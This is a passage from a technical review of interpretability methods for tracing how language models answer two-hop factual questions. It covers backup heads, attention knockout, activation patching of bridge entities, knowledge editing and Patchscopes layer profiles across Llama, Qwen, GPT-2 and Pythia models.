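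In another mechanism, neurons normally cancel part of what an earlier head writes. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and later neurons subtract 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes that subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. When one late head in Llama 7B was removed, the neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested.

Rushing and Nanda also discuss a more speculative explanation, in which several heads can do the same task and a later one does it if earlier ones have not. This would be a particular problem for a sliding window. If the cut stops "is" from attending to the title in layers 15 to 19, a head in layer 25 might attend to it instead. They note that some basic kinds of head do not seem to have replacements, which is evidence against the idea as a general rule.

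### Finding the backup heads

The clearest example comes from a task in which GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name, here "Mary". Three attention heads, known as name movers, help write the name at the last position. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing all three heads lowered the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names by only 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29.

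Removing these three heads can make them seem less important than they are, because other heads compensate. Eight heads that earlier work had identified as backups raised their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68 when the three were removed. When Gong and colleagues held the backups at their normal outputs so that they couldn't respond, the difference between the names fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

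A backup that does nothing in the intact model can look exactly like an irrelevant head if one tests each head alone. Their method therefore tests every head twice, with the main heads present and with them removed:

growth = effect of removing the head after the main heads are gone − effect of removing it alone

A backup head scores high, while a head that is irrelevant or matters equally in both conditions scores near zero. When heads are ranked by this growth, a known backup comes above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that looks only at the intact model and 50% for chance. When three other heads were removed instead, with similar damage, the figure was only about 40%, so the method depends on removing the right heads first. On a wider range of mechanisms, growth agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation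 was only 0.123, so the method's success in finding the known backups may not carry over fully to other tasks.

The same comparison could work for cuts between positions. Suppose that stopping "is" from attending to "Imagine" in layers 15 to 19 lowers the answer's probability by 5%, and doing so in layers 23 to 27 lowers it by 3%. If blocking both windows lowers it by 60%, one window probably serves as a backup for the other, which blocking either alone would not reveal.

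### When a cut does have an effect

A large fall in performance can also mislead, because the cut puts the model into a state that never normally occurs. During training, "is" could always attend to every earlier token. Rushing and Nanda point out that an intervention may produce hidden states that no input could produce, and that there is no reason to expect a model to respond to them sensibly. They first assumed that self-repair served a purpose in the model, but later found that part of it was a side effect of layer norm, and a fall in performance could be a side effect too.

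Geva and colleagues attribute the larger falls from wider windows to the model no longer processing the context properly. If so, part of the fall at 21 layers may come from general damage rather than the loss of one particular fact.

Reading what the model writes after the cut helps show what the cut disrupted. With no access to the title, the model should behave roughly as it does on "The spouse of the performer is" and guess the name of some famous person's spouse. If it does, it has lost the information about the song but can still follow the rest of the prompt. If it produces fragments or repeats a word, the cut has probably broken something more general, and the fall in probability is weak evidence about where the title information moved.

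Rushing and Nanda recommend interventions that keep the model closer to its normal states. The researcher can either avoid replacing outputs with zeros, which changes the length of the residual stream most, or hold the layer norm's divisor at its original value. In attention knockout, the researcher can hold the divisor fixed, leave the first position open, and use the narrowest window that still gives a clear effect. If the fall remains after all of these changes, general damage is a less likely explanation.

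### Recall, heuristics and guesswork

The layer profile also depends on how the model reaches its answers. Given "Astrid Lindgren was born in", a model may answer "Sweden" because it has learned where she was born or because her name sounds Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined the 1,209 GPT-2 prompts that earlier work had treated as examples of recall. They judged that the model probably relied on such heuristics for 510 of them, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for it to have memorised the fact.

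They therefore built separate sets of prompts for four situations:

- For exact recall, the answer had to be correct, the subject well known by its number of Wikipedia page views, and the prompt free of obvious cues. The model also had to give the answer consistently across different wordings.
- For heuristics, they used invented people, about whom the model could not have memorised anything, and kept answers that were consistent and matched a known bias.
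- For guesswork, they kept answers of the right type, such as a city for a birthplace, that the model did not give consistently.
- For generic text, they took Wikipedia sentences whose next word was unlikely to be a fact.

They then repeated the knockout test on GPT-2 XL, the version with 1.5 billion parameters, using the same windows of nine layers. The greatest falls in the probability of the model's prediction were roughly as follows:

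| Situation | Last position can't attend to the subject | Last position can't attend to the other words |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 80% | 15% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics | No fall | 20% |
| Generic text | 7% | 50% |

Geva and colleagues reported 60% for the subject, which lies between the figures for exact recall and guesswork. Saynova and colleagues suggest that the earlier profile averaged over both. The relation's large early effect seems to come mostly from prompts on which the model guesses, since it is much weaker for exact recall.

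Blocking attention to the name had no effect on heuristics, which is odd because a model that infers a nationality from a person's name must use the name. One reason may be that the set also contains answers that depend only on the wording, such as "London" after "was born in", whatever the name. Another may be that information from the name travels indirectly. All the prompts put the subject first, so this information can pass through the tokens of "was born in". This route is plausible because, in a different test that restored hidden states in a damaged run, the subject's last token mattered more for heuristics than for generic text.

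Mixing the sets can hide these differences. Saynova and colleagues ran that second test on a mix of 330 examples of exact recall, 340 of heuristics and 330 of guesswork. The average profile looked like exact recall, although about two-thirds of the examples did not show that pattern on their own. Exact recall may dominate the average because the model tends to give those answers a higher probability.

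The same applies to two-hop profiles that include shortcuts. Sorting the questions helps only if the criteria are good. Saynova and colleagues found that their results changed with prediction probability even within a single set, which suggests that their criteria did not fully separate the situations.

### Differences between models

The order in which the relation and the subject reach the last position varies between models. Fierro and colleagues repeated the knockout test on three multilingual models. Subject information mattered most in the later layers of all three, as in GPT-2. In the 32-layer XGLM, the non-subject words mattered most in early layers but remained important to the end. In EuroLLM and mT5, their effect had two peaks, one early and one late. MLPs also played a larger part in producing the answer for most languages in EuroLLM and XGLM, though attention still dominated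 in English.

The first stage of recall may differ too. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They set the outputs of either the attention sublayers or the MLPs to zero at the subject's last token, over five consecutive layers, rather than cutting attention between positions. They counted how many of the top 50 tokens were close in meaning to words associated with the subject.

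Removing the early MLPs sharply reduced the count in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model derived from Qwen, removing early attention also reduced it sharply. A second test was to add noise to the subject, restore the normal output of one sublayer at a time, and measure how much of the answer's probability returned. Restoring early attention had a large effect in the Qwen-based models, consistent with the first test.

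A third test gave a different result. This time they restored the subject's hidden state but kept one sublayer at its noisy output, choosing the layers where the earlier effects were most concentrated. The table gives the share of the recovery that this prevented:

| Model | Attention kept noisy | MLP kept noisy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
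| DeepSeek model based on Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

Choe and colleagues suggest that this test underestimates attention's role because information can bypass a blocked attention sublayer by other paths. That may be right, but MLPs are also clearly important in the Qwen-based models. Some models were exceptions within their families. Removing early attention from Llama 3.2 3B had the clear effect expected of a Qwen model, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results. The evidence supports a larger role for early attention in most of the Qwen models tested, but not a complete change from MLPs to attention.

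Early attention at the subject's last token has to combine the pieces of a name before the model can look anything up, so removing it could damage the lookup even if it retrieves no facts itself. Choe and colleagues raise differences in how models split names into tokens as a possible cause but do not settle the question. A researcher studying Qwen should therefore cut attention from the title's last token to its earlier ones, as well as between "Imagine" and "is".

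## Replacing the bridge entity to test whether the model uses it

Blocking "is" from attending to "Imagine" can show that the answer depends on information at the title, but not whether that information is about Lennon. A researcher can test this with activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with a hidden state from another. If the state at the title represents Lennon and the model uses it to look up his spouse, replacing it with a state that represents Beyoncé should change the answer from Yoko Ono to Jay-Z.

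### The procedure and its controls

1. Run the model on a donor prompt, such as "This is about Beyoncé", and record the hidden state at the last token of her name after some layer.
2. Run "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" up to the same layer, replace the state at the first-hop position with the recorded one, and run the remaining layers.
3. Record whether the model still answers "Yoko Ono", and whether it now answers "Jay-Z".
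4. Repeat for every layer.

The donor prompt should be neutral, such as "This is about Beyoncé", which mentions neither a song nor a marriage. A state taken from "The spouse of the performer of Halo is" could change the answer to Jay-Z without representing Beyoncé, because it might hold only the song title or the finished answer.

Step 3 records two outcomes because a swap can destroy the old answer without producing the new one. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports both for models that compute on extra positions before they answer. Swapping the intermediate result at one of those positions changed the answer in 91.0% of cases, but the answer changed to match the new result in only 71.5% of cases. General damage from the swap could explain the gap of about 20 percentage points.

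Controls help to separate damage from a change of entity:

| State inserted at "Imagine" | Expected if the model uses the bridge entity | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Beyoncé, from a neutral sentence | Jay-Z | The model doesn't use the entity at this layer and position, or the state doesn't fit there |
| Lennon, from a neutral sentence | Yoko Ono | The replacement itself disrupts the model |
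| An unrelated entity, such as Toyota | Neither Yoko Ono nor Jay-Z | The answer comes from elsewhere in the prompt |
| Random noise of similar size | Neither Yoko Ono nor Jay-Z | The model doesn't need this state |

Zhang and colleagues used the same-entity control in their small transformer, taking the replacement from a different fact about the bridge entity. Liu and colleagues used noise to disturb the source entity's starting vector, ran the model, and copied one disturbed state at a time into a normal run. The fall in the answer's probability measures how much the answer depended on that state, but it doesn't show which entity the state represented.

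*Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* (2026) cites Wang and Xu (2025), who found that, for single facts, replacing a subject's state in the early and middle layers gives largely the same answers as replacing the subject's name in the prompt. This holds even when the new state comes from a prompt that asks about a different relation.

A swap can also target only part of a state. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated features, or learned patterns of activity, for Texas before it answered Austin. Replacing these with California features changed the answer to Sacramento. In a test of 40 questions about images of national flags, *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found that replacing only the components for the country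 could redirect the final answer, while replacing the whole internal state produced the intended answer every time. Replacing the whole state is more reliable, but it also transfers everything else the model computed at that position, possibly including the answer.

### Adding or erasing the entity's name

Two earlier studies changed how strongly a state expressed the bridge entity's name instead of replacing the state. In *Memory Injections*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023) summed the output vectors of the name's tokens in GPT-2, multiplied the sum by a chosen strength, and added the result to the output of one attention sublayer. For the prompt "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of", they injected "The Great Barrier Reef".

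They tried every layer with strengths from 1 to 15 and reported the best combination for each model and set of questions. On 106 handwritten questions, the right answer's probability rose by an average of 45% in GPT-2 Small and 68% in GPT-2 Large. On 1,000 generated questions, it rose by 424% and 204% respectively. Before the 424% rise, the right answer's probability averaged only 0.086%, so a question that started there would reach about 0.45%.

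Injecting common words instead usually lowered the answer's probability, although in GPT-2 Large the probability rose by 3.5% to 17.6% on the generated questions. The names therefore helped far more than arbitrary text. But common words such as "and" are a weak control for an entity, because injecting "The Great Barrier Reef" could promote "Australia" by association, without a second hop. Injecting the names of other reefs would have tested this better.

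Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, erased the bridge entity from the hidden state at the last position in LLaMA 2 7B and OpenAlpaca 3B. They looked for a replacement state that would give the entity's tokens the lowest score in the vocabulary under the logit lens, while leaving other tokens' scores almost unchanged. Doing this in layers 15 to 20 lowered the answer's probability, while erasing random tokens had almost no effect at any layer. This is good evidence that the model uses the entity there, at least in the form that the lens detects. The edit could miss a representation of the entity in a direction that the output matrix doesn't map to the entity's tokens.

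Li and colleagues then took two-hop questions that the model got wrong despite knowing both facts, and replaced sublayer outputs with those from the direct second-hop question. Replacing the attention output at the last position in layers 18 and 19 helped most. They conclude that attention there gathers and uses the bridge entity. But in the direct question, attention at the last position may already be extracting the final answer, as Geva and colleagues found for single facts. Copying its output from "The spouse of John Lennon is" could therefore insert the answer, Ono, rather than the bridge entity, Lennon.

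Their repair method, CREME, edits the matrix that produces this attention output. After the edit, LLaMA 2 7B gave the right answer a higher probability than its original wrong one on 87.5% of the edited questions, up from 59.5%, and on 52.9% of rewordings of those questions, up from 35.7%.

### Inserting the true bridge entity

In the November preprint *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) replaced whole states at the first-hop position in two-hop questions from MQuAKE, inserting the correct bridge entity rather than a different one. For example, in a question about the head of state of a person's country, Shi replaced the state at the end of "the country of citizenship of [person]" with the state for the country's name in "This is about Japan". If the model then answers correctly more often, the later layers can carry out the second hop from that state, and the model's own state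 was probably the obstacle.

| Model | No insertion | Best insertion | Entity named in the prompt | Layers where insertion works best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 20% | 34% | 2–10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3% | 26% | 33% | 0–10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4% | 20% | 22% | 6–12 |

All the scores are low, partly because Shi asked each question in only one wording and did not check whether the models knew the second fact. The fair upper limit is therefore the column where the prompt names the entity. Insertion closes 50% of the gap between the first and third columns in Qwen2.5, 77% in Llama 3 and 89% in Qwen3. Insertion at late layers fails in all three models.

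Shi ran a cleaner test on Qwen3-4B after teaching it an invented relation, a person's holiday destination. Inserting the destination at layers 8 to 16 raised accuracy on the second hop from 10% to 80%, while inserting it from layer 24 onwards gave at most 17%. This fits Biran and colleagues' account that a model fails when it finds the bridge entity too late. Their fix, back-patching, copies a state from a later layer into an earlier one on the same prompt.

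### Finding the layers that read the bridge entity

Insertion shows how late the entity can arrive and still be useful. To find the layer after which later positions no longer depend on reading it from the first-hop position, Shi blocked all of them from attending to that position from a chosen layer to the top of the model. This test used 242 to 277 questions per model that the model already answered correctly.

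In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, blocking from layer 22 preserved 86% of the correct answers and blocking from layer 24 preserved 99%. Shi defined the end of reading as the earliest layer from which blocking preserved at least 90%. By this definition, reading ended at layer 24 in Qwen2.5-7B, layer 18 in Llama 3 8B (95% preserved) and layer 26 in Qwen3-8B (93%).

An idealised case shows how the tests bound the reading layers. Suppose that "is" reads Lennon's identity from "Imagine" only in layers 12 to 20:

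- Inserting a new entity after layer 10 works fully, because all the reading happens later.
- Inserting it after layer 15 works partly, because layers 12 to 15 have already read the old state.
- Inserting it after layer 20 does nothing.
- Blocking attention from layer 12 removes the information completely, and blocking it from layer 21 has no effect.

The layer at which insertion starts to fail therefore marks the start of reading, and the layer from which blocking becomes harmless marks its end. In Qwen2.5, these are about layers 10 and 24. The lower edge of the insertion range, layer 2, is weaker evidence about reading, because in the very first layers the last token's state may not yet combine the parts of a longer name, so the inserted state may not identify the entity.

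When the second relation comes before the person's name, the model could also do part of the second hop at the first-hop position. If so, a country inserted there at layer 20 would leave fewer layers for looking up its head of state than one inserted at layer 8, and insertion would fail at late layers even if no other position had read the country yet. The information that later positions read up to layer 24 might then be the head of state rather than the country. The tests bound the layers in which the model uses the inserted entity and passes on the result, but they don't show what it passes on.

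Blocking attention from an early layer removed only 40% to 48% of the correct answers, so the model still gave more than half of them with almost no access to the first-hop position. It may have used other tokens of the person's name, taken a shortcut, or guessed. This makes the 90% rule more lenient than it looks. In Qwen3, blocking from layer 26 removed 7% of all correct answers, but that is about one in six of the answers that blocking could remove.

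### Facts that a fine-tuned model can state but not use

Shi then applied the insertion test to edited facts. One edit in MQuAKE says that gelato was created in Portugal. After fine-tuning on this edit, Qwen2.5 still answered "Rome" when asked for the capital of the country where gelato originated. The preprint covers 213 questions where the edit changes the first hop and the model already knows the second. Fine-tuned models recalled the new facts 97% to 100% of the time but answered only 30% of the two-hop questions correctly. The unedited models had answered 51% to 54% of the same questions correctly with the original facts.

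To see what the fine-tuned state represented, Shi compared it with the unedited model's states for the old and new entities, taken from sentences such as "This is about Italy" and "This is about Portugal". At layer 24 of Qwen2.5, the state was closer to the new entity in 38% of questions after fine-tuning, and in 23% before, when the model had no reason to associate the new entity with the subject. Distance is therefore a noisy measure of which entity a state represents, and the rise of 15 percentage points matters more than the 38%.

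Repairing the state gives stronger evidence. Shi replaced it in the edited model with the unedited model's state for the new entity, without changing the weights or the rest of the prompt. Shi repeated this for fine-tuning and several other editing methods, using the sentence-completion form of the 213 questions. In Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from between 21% and 28%, depending on the method, to 54% or 55%. It reached 35% to 45% in Llama 3 and 45% to 51% in Qwen3. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%, so the improvement depends on which entity is inserted.

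The reverse swap also worked. In models trained to have the right state at this position, putting the old entity back reduced accuracy from 51–53% to 12–31%. Together, these swaps are strong evidence that the model can use the entity at the first-hop position to choose its answer, but weaker evidence about how unedited models normally represent it. When Shi inserted the correct entity into the unedited models, accuracy also rose, from 51% to 68% in Qwen2.5, 43% to 57% in Llama 3 and 45% to 58% in Qwen3. The models' own states were therefore often less useful than a state taken from the entity's name.

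Shi also compared the insertion results with the logit lens, using 1,302 books and other works whose authors Qwen2.5 could name. At the end of "was written by", the lens ranked the author among its top ten tokens for 78% of them. At the first-hop position of prompts about where the author died, it did so for at most 0.1% at every layer from 8 to 26. The model still answered 27% of a set of 758 such two-hop questions, and 39% when Shi inserted the author's state at layer 8. Shi takes this as evidence that the model stores the author as a word to say rather than as an entity that a second hop can use. However, the author's name is the next word only in the "was written by" prompt, so a decoder that favours next-word predictions would show much of this difference even if both states represented the author.

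### Training the state to match the entity

If the wrong state is the obstacle, training could correct it directly. Shi's method, LEGIBLE, adds two terms to the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

L = L_LM + w · (L_read + L_keep)

L_LM is the usual loss on sentences that state the new fact, and w is a weight, set to 3. The main new term is

L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

where h is the edited model's state at the end of a description such as "the country of origin of gelato", and e is the unedited model's state for "Portugal" in "This is about Portugal". Both come from the layer where reading ends, so layer 24 in Qwen2.5. Minimising the distance makes the description's state resemble that of the entity's name. L_keep holds the corresponding states for three other subjects of the same relation where they were, to discourage the model from placing the origin of every food in Portugal.

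The table gives accuracy on the 213 questions. CaKE trains on extra reasoning examples written by another language model, and AlphaEdit changes early MLPs at the subject's position.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| AlphaEdit | 53% | 46% | 48% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

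The scoring is generous because it counts an answer as correct if the right name appears anywhere in the output, for either of two wordings. Under a stricter score that rejects answers mentioning the bridge entity or the old answer, LEGIBLE falls to 45–53% and the unedited models fall to 30–37%, so LEGIBLE still scores higher.

To test whether the form of the target matters, Shi kept everything else fixed and trained the state to match other vectors. The new entity's output vector gave 22% to 23% and its input vector gave 25% to 27%, both worse than ordinary fine-tuning. A vector that makes the model output "Portugal" is thus a poor substitute for the model's state when it processes the word. This is reason for caution about methods that inject output vectors, such as that of Sakarvadia and colleagues.

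LEGIBLE also improved results on the test set of Balesni and colleagues, which links fictional people to real entities. Llama 3 8B scored 17% with fine-tuning and 49% with LEGIBLE, compared with 67% when the question named the real entity. But LEGIBLE also changed facts other than the edited one. Llama 3 retained only 46% of its facts about other subjects of the same relation, compared with 26% after fine-tuning.

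AlphaEdit retained 93% to 99% of such facts, but its edits worked mainly as first hops. When an edit changed only the second hop, AlphaEdit answered 6% to 12% of the two-hop questions, compared with 73% to 94% for LEGIBLE. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a fact written into early layers is hard to use as a second hop.

### Attention heads that may carry the bridge entity

Replacing a state at the first-hop position does not identify the components that pass information from that state to the answer. Kim and colleagues searched for these components in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which each have 5,120 attention heads. They call the heads they found "bridge routing heads".

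Their score compares three kinds of question: the first hop alone, the full two-hop question, and the second hop with the bridge entity named. For each kind, they estimate a head's importance from how strongly the model's error responds to a small change in the size of the head's output. They then standardise the values, so that z is the number of standard deviations by which a head exceeds the average, and compute

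score = z(first hop) + z(two-hop) − z(second hop)

A head that scores 2, 3 and 1 gets 4, while one with the same two-hop score but scores of 0 on the first hop and 3 on the second gets 0. The formula is meant to favour heads that matter when the model has to infer the bridge entity and penalise those that matter when the prompt supplies it. In practice, ranking heads by the two-hop term alone gives almost the same order (rank correlation 0.962), and the other terms mainly reduce the number of heads selected.

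Kim and colleagues then used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. They kept a head only if ablating it made the right answer less likely. This left 70 general heads in Llama and 42 in Qwen that had scored highly in all five languages, plus separate sets for Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Most of the Llama heads are in layers 14 to 38 of 80, and the Qwen heads are concentrated in layers 47 to 57.

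They then ablated all the general heads together and measured the rise in the negative log probability of the right answer. For comparison, they ablated equally many random heads from the same layers. They also tried the reverse, doubling the general heads' outputs on questions that the model answered correctly in English but not in the other language:

| Model and language | Rise after ablating general heads | Rise after ablating random heads | Failures corrected by doubling general heads |
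|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Korean | 2.07 | 0.053 | 41.0% |
| Llama, Chinese | 1.98 | 0.048 | 51.5% |
| Llama, Japanese | 1.68 | 0.040 | 51.7% |
| Llama, Spanish | 1.87 | 0.042 | 36.9% |
| Qwen, Korean | 1.15 | 0.014 | 23.0% |
| Qwen, Chinese | 1.02 | 0.020 | 31.7% |
| Qwen, Japanese | 0.92 | 0.012 | 12.0% |
| Qwen, Spanish | 0.84 | 0.009 | 34.8% |

Ablating the general heads had 39 to 89 times the effect of ablating random ones. For Korean questions in Llama, the typical probability of the right answer fell from about 49% to 6%, while ablating random heads left it at about 46%. The heads clearly matter, but the ratio exaggerates how specific they are to two-hop reasoning, because Kim and colleagues had selected heads that were important for these questions, and random heads do very little. They also measured the effect only on two-hop questions. If ablating the same heads hurt performance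 as much on questions that name the bridge entity, the heads would be important for recalling facts in general rather than for carrying the bridge.

Doubling the general heads corrected 45.3% of failures in Llama and 25.3% in Qwen, while doubling random heads corrected 10.2% and 5.4% on average. Doubling the general heads also made some correct answers wrong. Of 400 questions that each model had answered correctly, Llama still got 89.5% right and Qwen 87.3%. It is unclear why doubling helps. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model gives these heads too little weight when it fails, but their output was within about 1% of the same size on failed and successful questions. They acknowledge that the output may instead point in the wrong direction.

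The evidence that the heads carry the bridge entity comes from Patchscopes and is weaker than the evidence that they matter. Kim and colleagues inserted the hidden state of the layer that contains a head, not the head's output. That state also includes the output of the layer's other 63 heads and everything earlier layers wrote to the residual stream. If Patchscopes decodes "Australia" from it, this head may not have moved the bridge entity there.

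A head also passed if the bridge entity appeared in just one of five trials. One accepted output, for a question about the developer of Windows Update, describes a Samsung computer that runs Windows XP and mentions that Microsoft created the system. The model could have written this from the word "Windows" alone. Requiring three successes out of five would reduce the language-specific heads from 59 to 14 in Llama and from 184 to 71 in Qwen. Kim and colleagues did not apply the Patchscopes check to the general heads, although these had the largest effects in the ablation tests.

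## A complete layer profile: the study of Llama and Pythia models

Biran and colleagues used most of the methods described so far to build one account of how a model answers a two-hop question. In this account, early layers identify John Lennon at "Imagine", middle layers pass information about him to "is", and later layers retrieve Yoko Ono there. When a model fails even though it can recall each fact separately, the researchers suspect that it identified Lennon too late, when the remaining layers no longer held the fact about his wife. Their published tables are detailed enough for readers to check each of these claims.

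### Where the two entities first appear

The study covered six models, with 172 to 656 correctly answered questions and 202 to 595 incorrectly answered ones per model. It used Patchscopes to look for the bridge entity at the first-hop position, and for both the bridge and target entities at the last position. For each question, it recorded the earliest layer from which Patchscopes produced the entity's name.

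Dividing a layer's number by the model's total number of layers gives the layer's relative depth, which lets us compare models of different sizes. The table shows the average first layer for correctly answered questions, with relative depth in brackets.

| Model | Layers | Bridge at first-hop position | Bridge at last position | Target at last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 (28%) | 15.3 (48%) | 16.2 (51%) |
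| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 (19%) | 18.2 (46%) | 16.9 (42%) |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 (28%) | 14.3 (45%) | 13.5 (42%) |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 (34%) | 35.2 (44%) | 30.7 (38%) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 (17%) | 11.4 (36%) | 14.1 (44%) |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 (14%) | 12.2 (34%) | 13.5 (38%) |

The most consistent result, found in all six models, is that the bridge entity appears at the first-hop position 5 to 11 layers before it appears at the last position. This is the order one would expect if the model identified Lennon at "Imagine" and then moved that information to the last position.

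In every model, the bridge also appears at the first-hop position before the target appears at the last position, but the gap between their average layers varies widely. It is 23% to 27% of the model's depth in the LLaMA 2 and Pythia models, 14% in LLaMA 3 8B, and less than 5% (3.6 of 80 layers) in LLaMA 3 70B. The idea that early layers handle the first hop and later layers handle the second therefore fits LLaMA 3 70B, the largest model, least well.

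Relative depth is only a rough guide. Layer 8 of 32 and layer 20 of 80 have the same relative depth, but a larger model may not lengthen every stage of its computation in proportion. The layer numbers are also probably too low, because Biran and colleagues inserted each state at every layer and sampled three texts each time, which makes false hits at early layers more likely.

The order is less clear at the last position. If the model moved Lennon to "is" and then looked up Ono there, the bridge should appear at that position before the target. But in LLaMA 2 13B and both LLaMA 3 models, the target appears first on average, and in the 70-billion-parameter model it appears 4.5 layers earlier. Liu and colleagues used a similar procedure on the two-hop questions in MQuAKE. In Llama 3 8B, the target appeared at the last position at layer 10.1 on average and the bridge at layer 11.8. In GPT-J,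 the bridge appeared first, at layer 7.8, and the target at layer 8.4.

One possible reason is that Patchscopes carries out the second hop itself. Another is that the model completes both hops at "Imagine" and passes the finished answer to "is". Looking for Ono at the first-hop position would test the second explanation, but Biran and colleagues don't report that measurement. Liu and colleagues looked for the target at the last token of the source entity. In Llama 3 8B, it appeared at layer 5.2 on average, close to the bridge at 4.6. Hits in such early layers could be accidents or direct associations, but it is also possible that some answers are complete before anything reaches the last position.

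### What the averages leave out

Each average covers only the questions for which decoding succeeded. In LLaMA 2 7B, Patchscopes found the bridge at the first-hop position in 56% of the 388 correct questions (about 217) and the target at the last position in 73% (about 283). The two groups must share at least 112 questions, so there could be up to 171 questions for which Patchscopes found the target but did not find the bridge at "Imagine". The averages of 8.9 and 16.2 may therefore describe partly different questions.

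An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose that a researcher tests three questions:

| Question | First layer with the bridge | First layer with the target |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Not found |
| B | 20 | 15 |
| C | Not found | 25 |
| Average | 12.5 | 20 |

On average, the bridge appears 7.5 layers before the target. But in question B, the only question where both were found, the target appears first.

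The same problem applies to the reversed order at the last position. In LLaMA 2 13B, Patchscopes found the bridge there in 34% of questions and the target in 71%, so it may have found both in only 5% of questions. The averages therefore don't prove that the target came first in any particular question.

A researcher could settle this without new experiments by taking the questions in which both entities were decoded and counting how often the bridge came first. Plotting the share of all questions in which each entity has appeared by a given layer would also help, because it would show how often decoding fails. Biran and colleagues have a similar plot for LLaMA 2 13B, which shows the percentage of all correctly answered questions in which an entity first appears at each layer. In that plot, the bridge appears at the first-hop position almost only in the early layers.

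A second plot for the same model shows which combinations of source layer and insertion layer reveal the bridge entity. States from early layers reveal it when inserted at a range of layers, but states from late layers do so almost only when inserted after the final layer, which is roughly the same as projecting them onto the vocabulary. The late-layer successes may only reflect next-word predictions, like the last-layer peak that Yang and colleagues found, so the early-layer ones are more relevant to the first hop.

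### How information reaches the last position

To detect movement from "Imagine" to "is", Biran and colleagues counted a question as positive if any of three tests succeeded:

- Blocking attention from "is" to "Imagine" in a window of seven layers changed the answer.
- The bridge entity was the top token in the vocabulary projection of an attention or MLP update at "is".
- Patchscopes found the bridge entity at "is".

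At least one test succeeded in 78% to 97% of the correctly answered questions. The first sign of movement came at 31% to 40% of the model's depth on average. In all six models, this is after the bridge first appears at "Imagine" and before the target first appears at "is", as the proposed sequence requires.

Combining the tests makes the results hard to interpret, because three tests allow more false hits than one, and taking the earliest hit lowers the average layer. More importantly, the projection and Patchscopes test for Lennon specifically, while the attention test shows only that some necessary information came from the title. In LLaMA 3 8B, the combined figure is 78%, but Patchscopes found the bridge at the last position in only 37% of questions. At least 41% of the questions were therefore counted only because of the other two tests, and the published figures don't separate those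 tests' results.

The seven-layer window also limits how precisely the attention test can locate the movement. It covers 22% of a 32-layer model and 9% of an 80-layer one. Assigning a window to its first layer instead of its middle one shifts the result by three layers, which is more than the 1.3 layers between the average for movement and the average for the bridge at the first-hop position in LLaMA 3 8B.

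For the last stage, Biran and colleagues projected the updates at "is" and checked whether the top token was the first token of the model's answer. In all six models, MLP updates met this test for more of the questions answered correctly (18% to 69%) than attention updates did (10% to 29%). Geva and colleagues had found the opposite for single facts in GPT-2 and GPT-J. The two studies have no model in common, so the difference could come from the models as easily as from the second hop. For at least 73% of the questions LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly, no MLP or attention update had the answer's first token on top, so this test misses most of what happens in that model.

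These updates appear at 62% to 87% of the model's depth, well after the layer where Patchscopes first detects the target. Vocabulary projection works best in late layers, so the two methods could produce this gap even if they were detecting the same process. The gap therefore doesn't establish that the model retrieves Ono in the middle layers and prepares to write her name later.

### Do failed questions have a later first hop?

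According to Biran and colleagues, when the model gets a question wrong, it generally resolves entities later but moves information and extracts its answer earlier than when it gets a question right. The tables support only part of this claim.

| Model | Bridge found at first-hop position: right / wrong answers | First layer with the bridge: right / wrong | First layer with movement: right / wrong |
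|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 56% / 41% | 8.9 / 9.1 | 12.8 / 8.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 49% / 48% | 7.7 / 7.4 | 15.5 / 17.0 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 46% / 46% | 8.9 / 11.9 | 10.2 / 7.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 63% / 57% | 27.1 / 29.2 | 29.1 / 20.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% / 78% | 5.4 / 4.9 | 11.9 / 8.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 73% / 61% | 5.0 / 6.3 | 11.2 / 9.3 |

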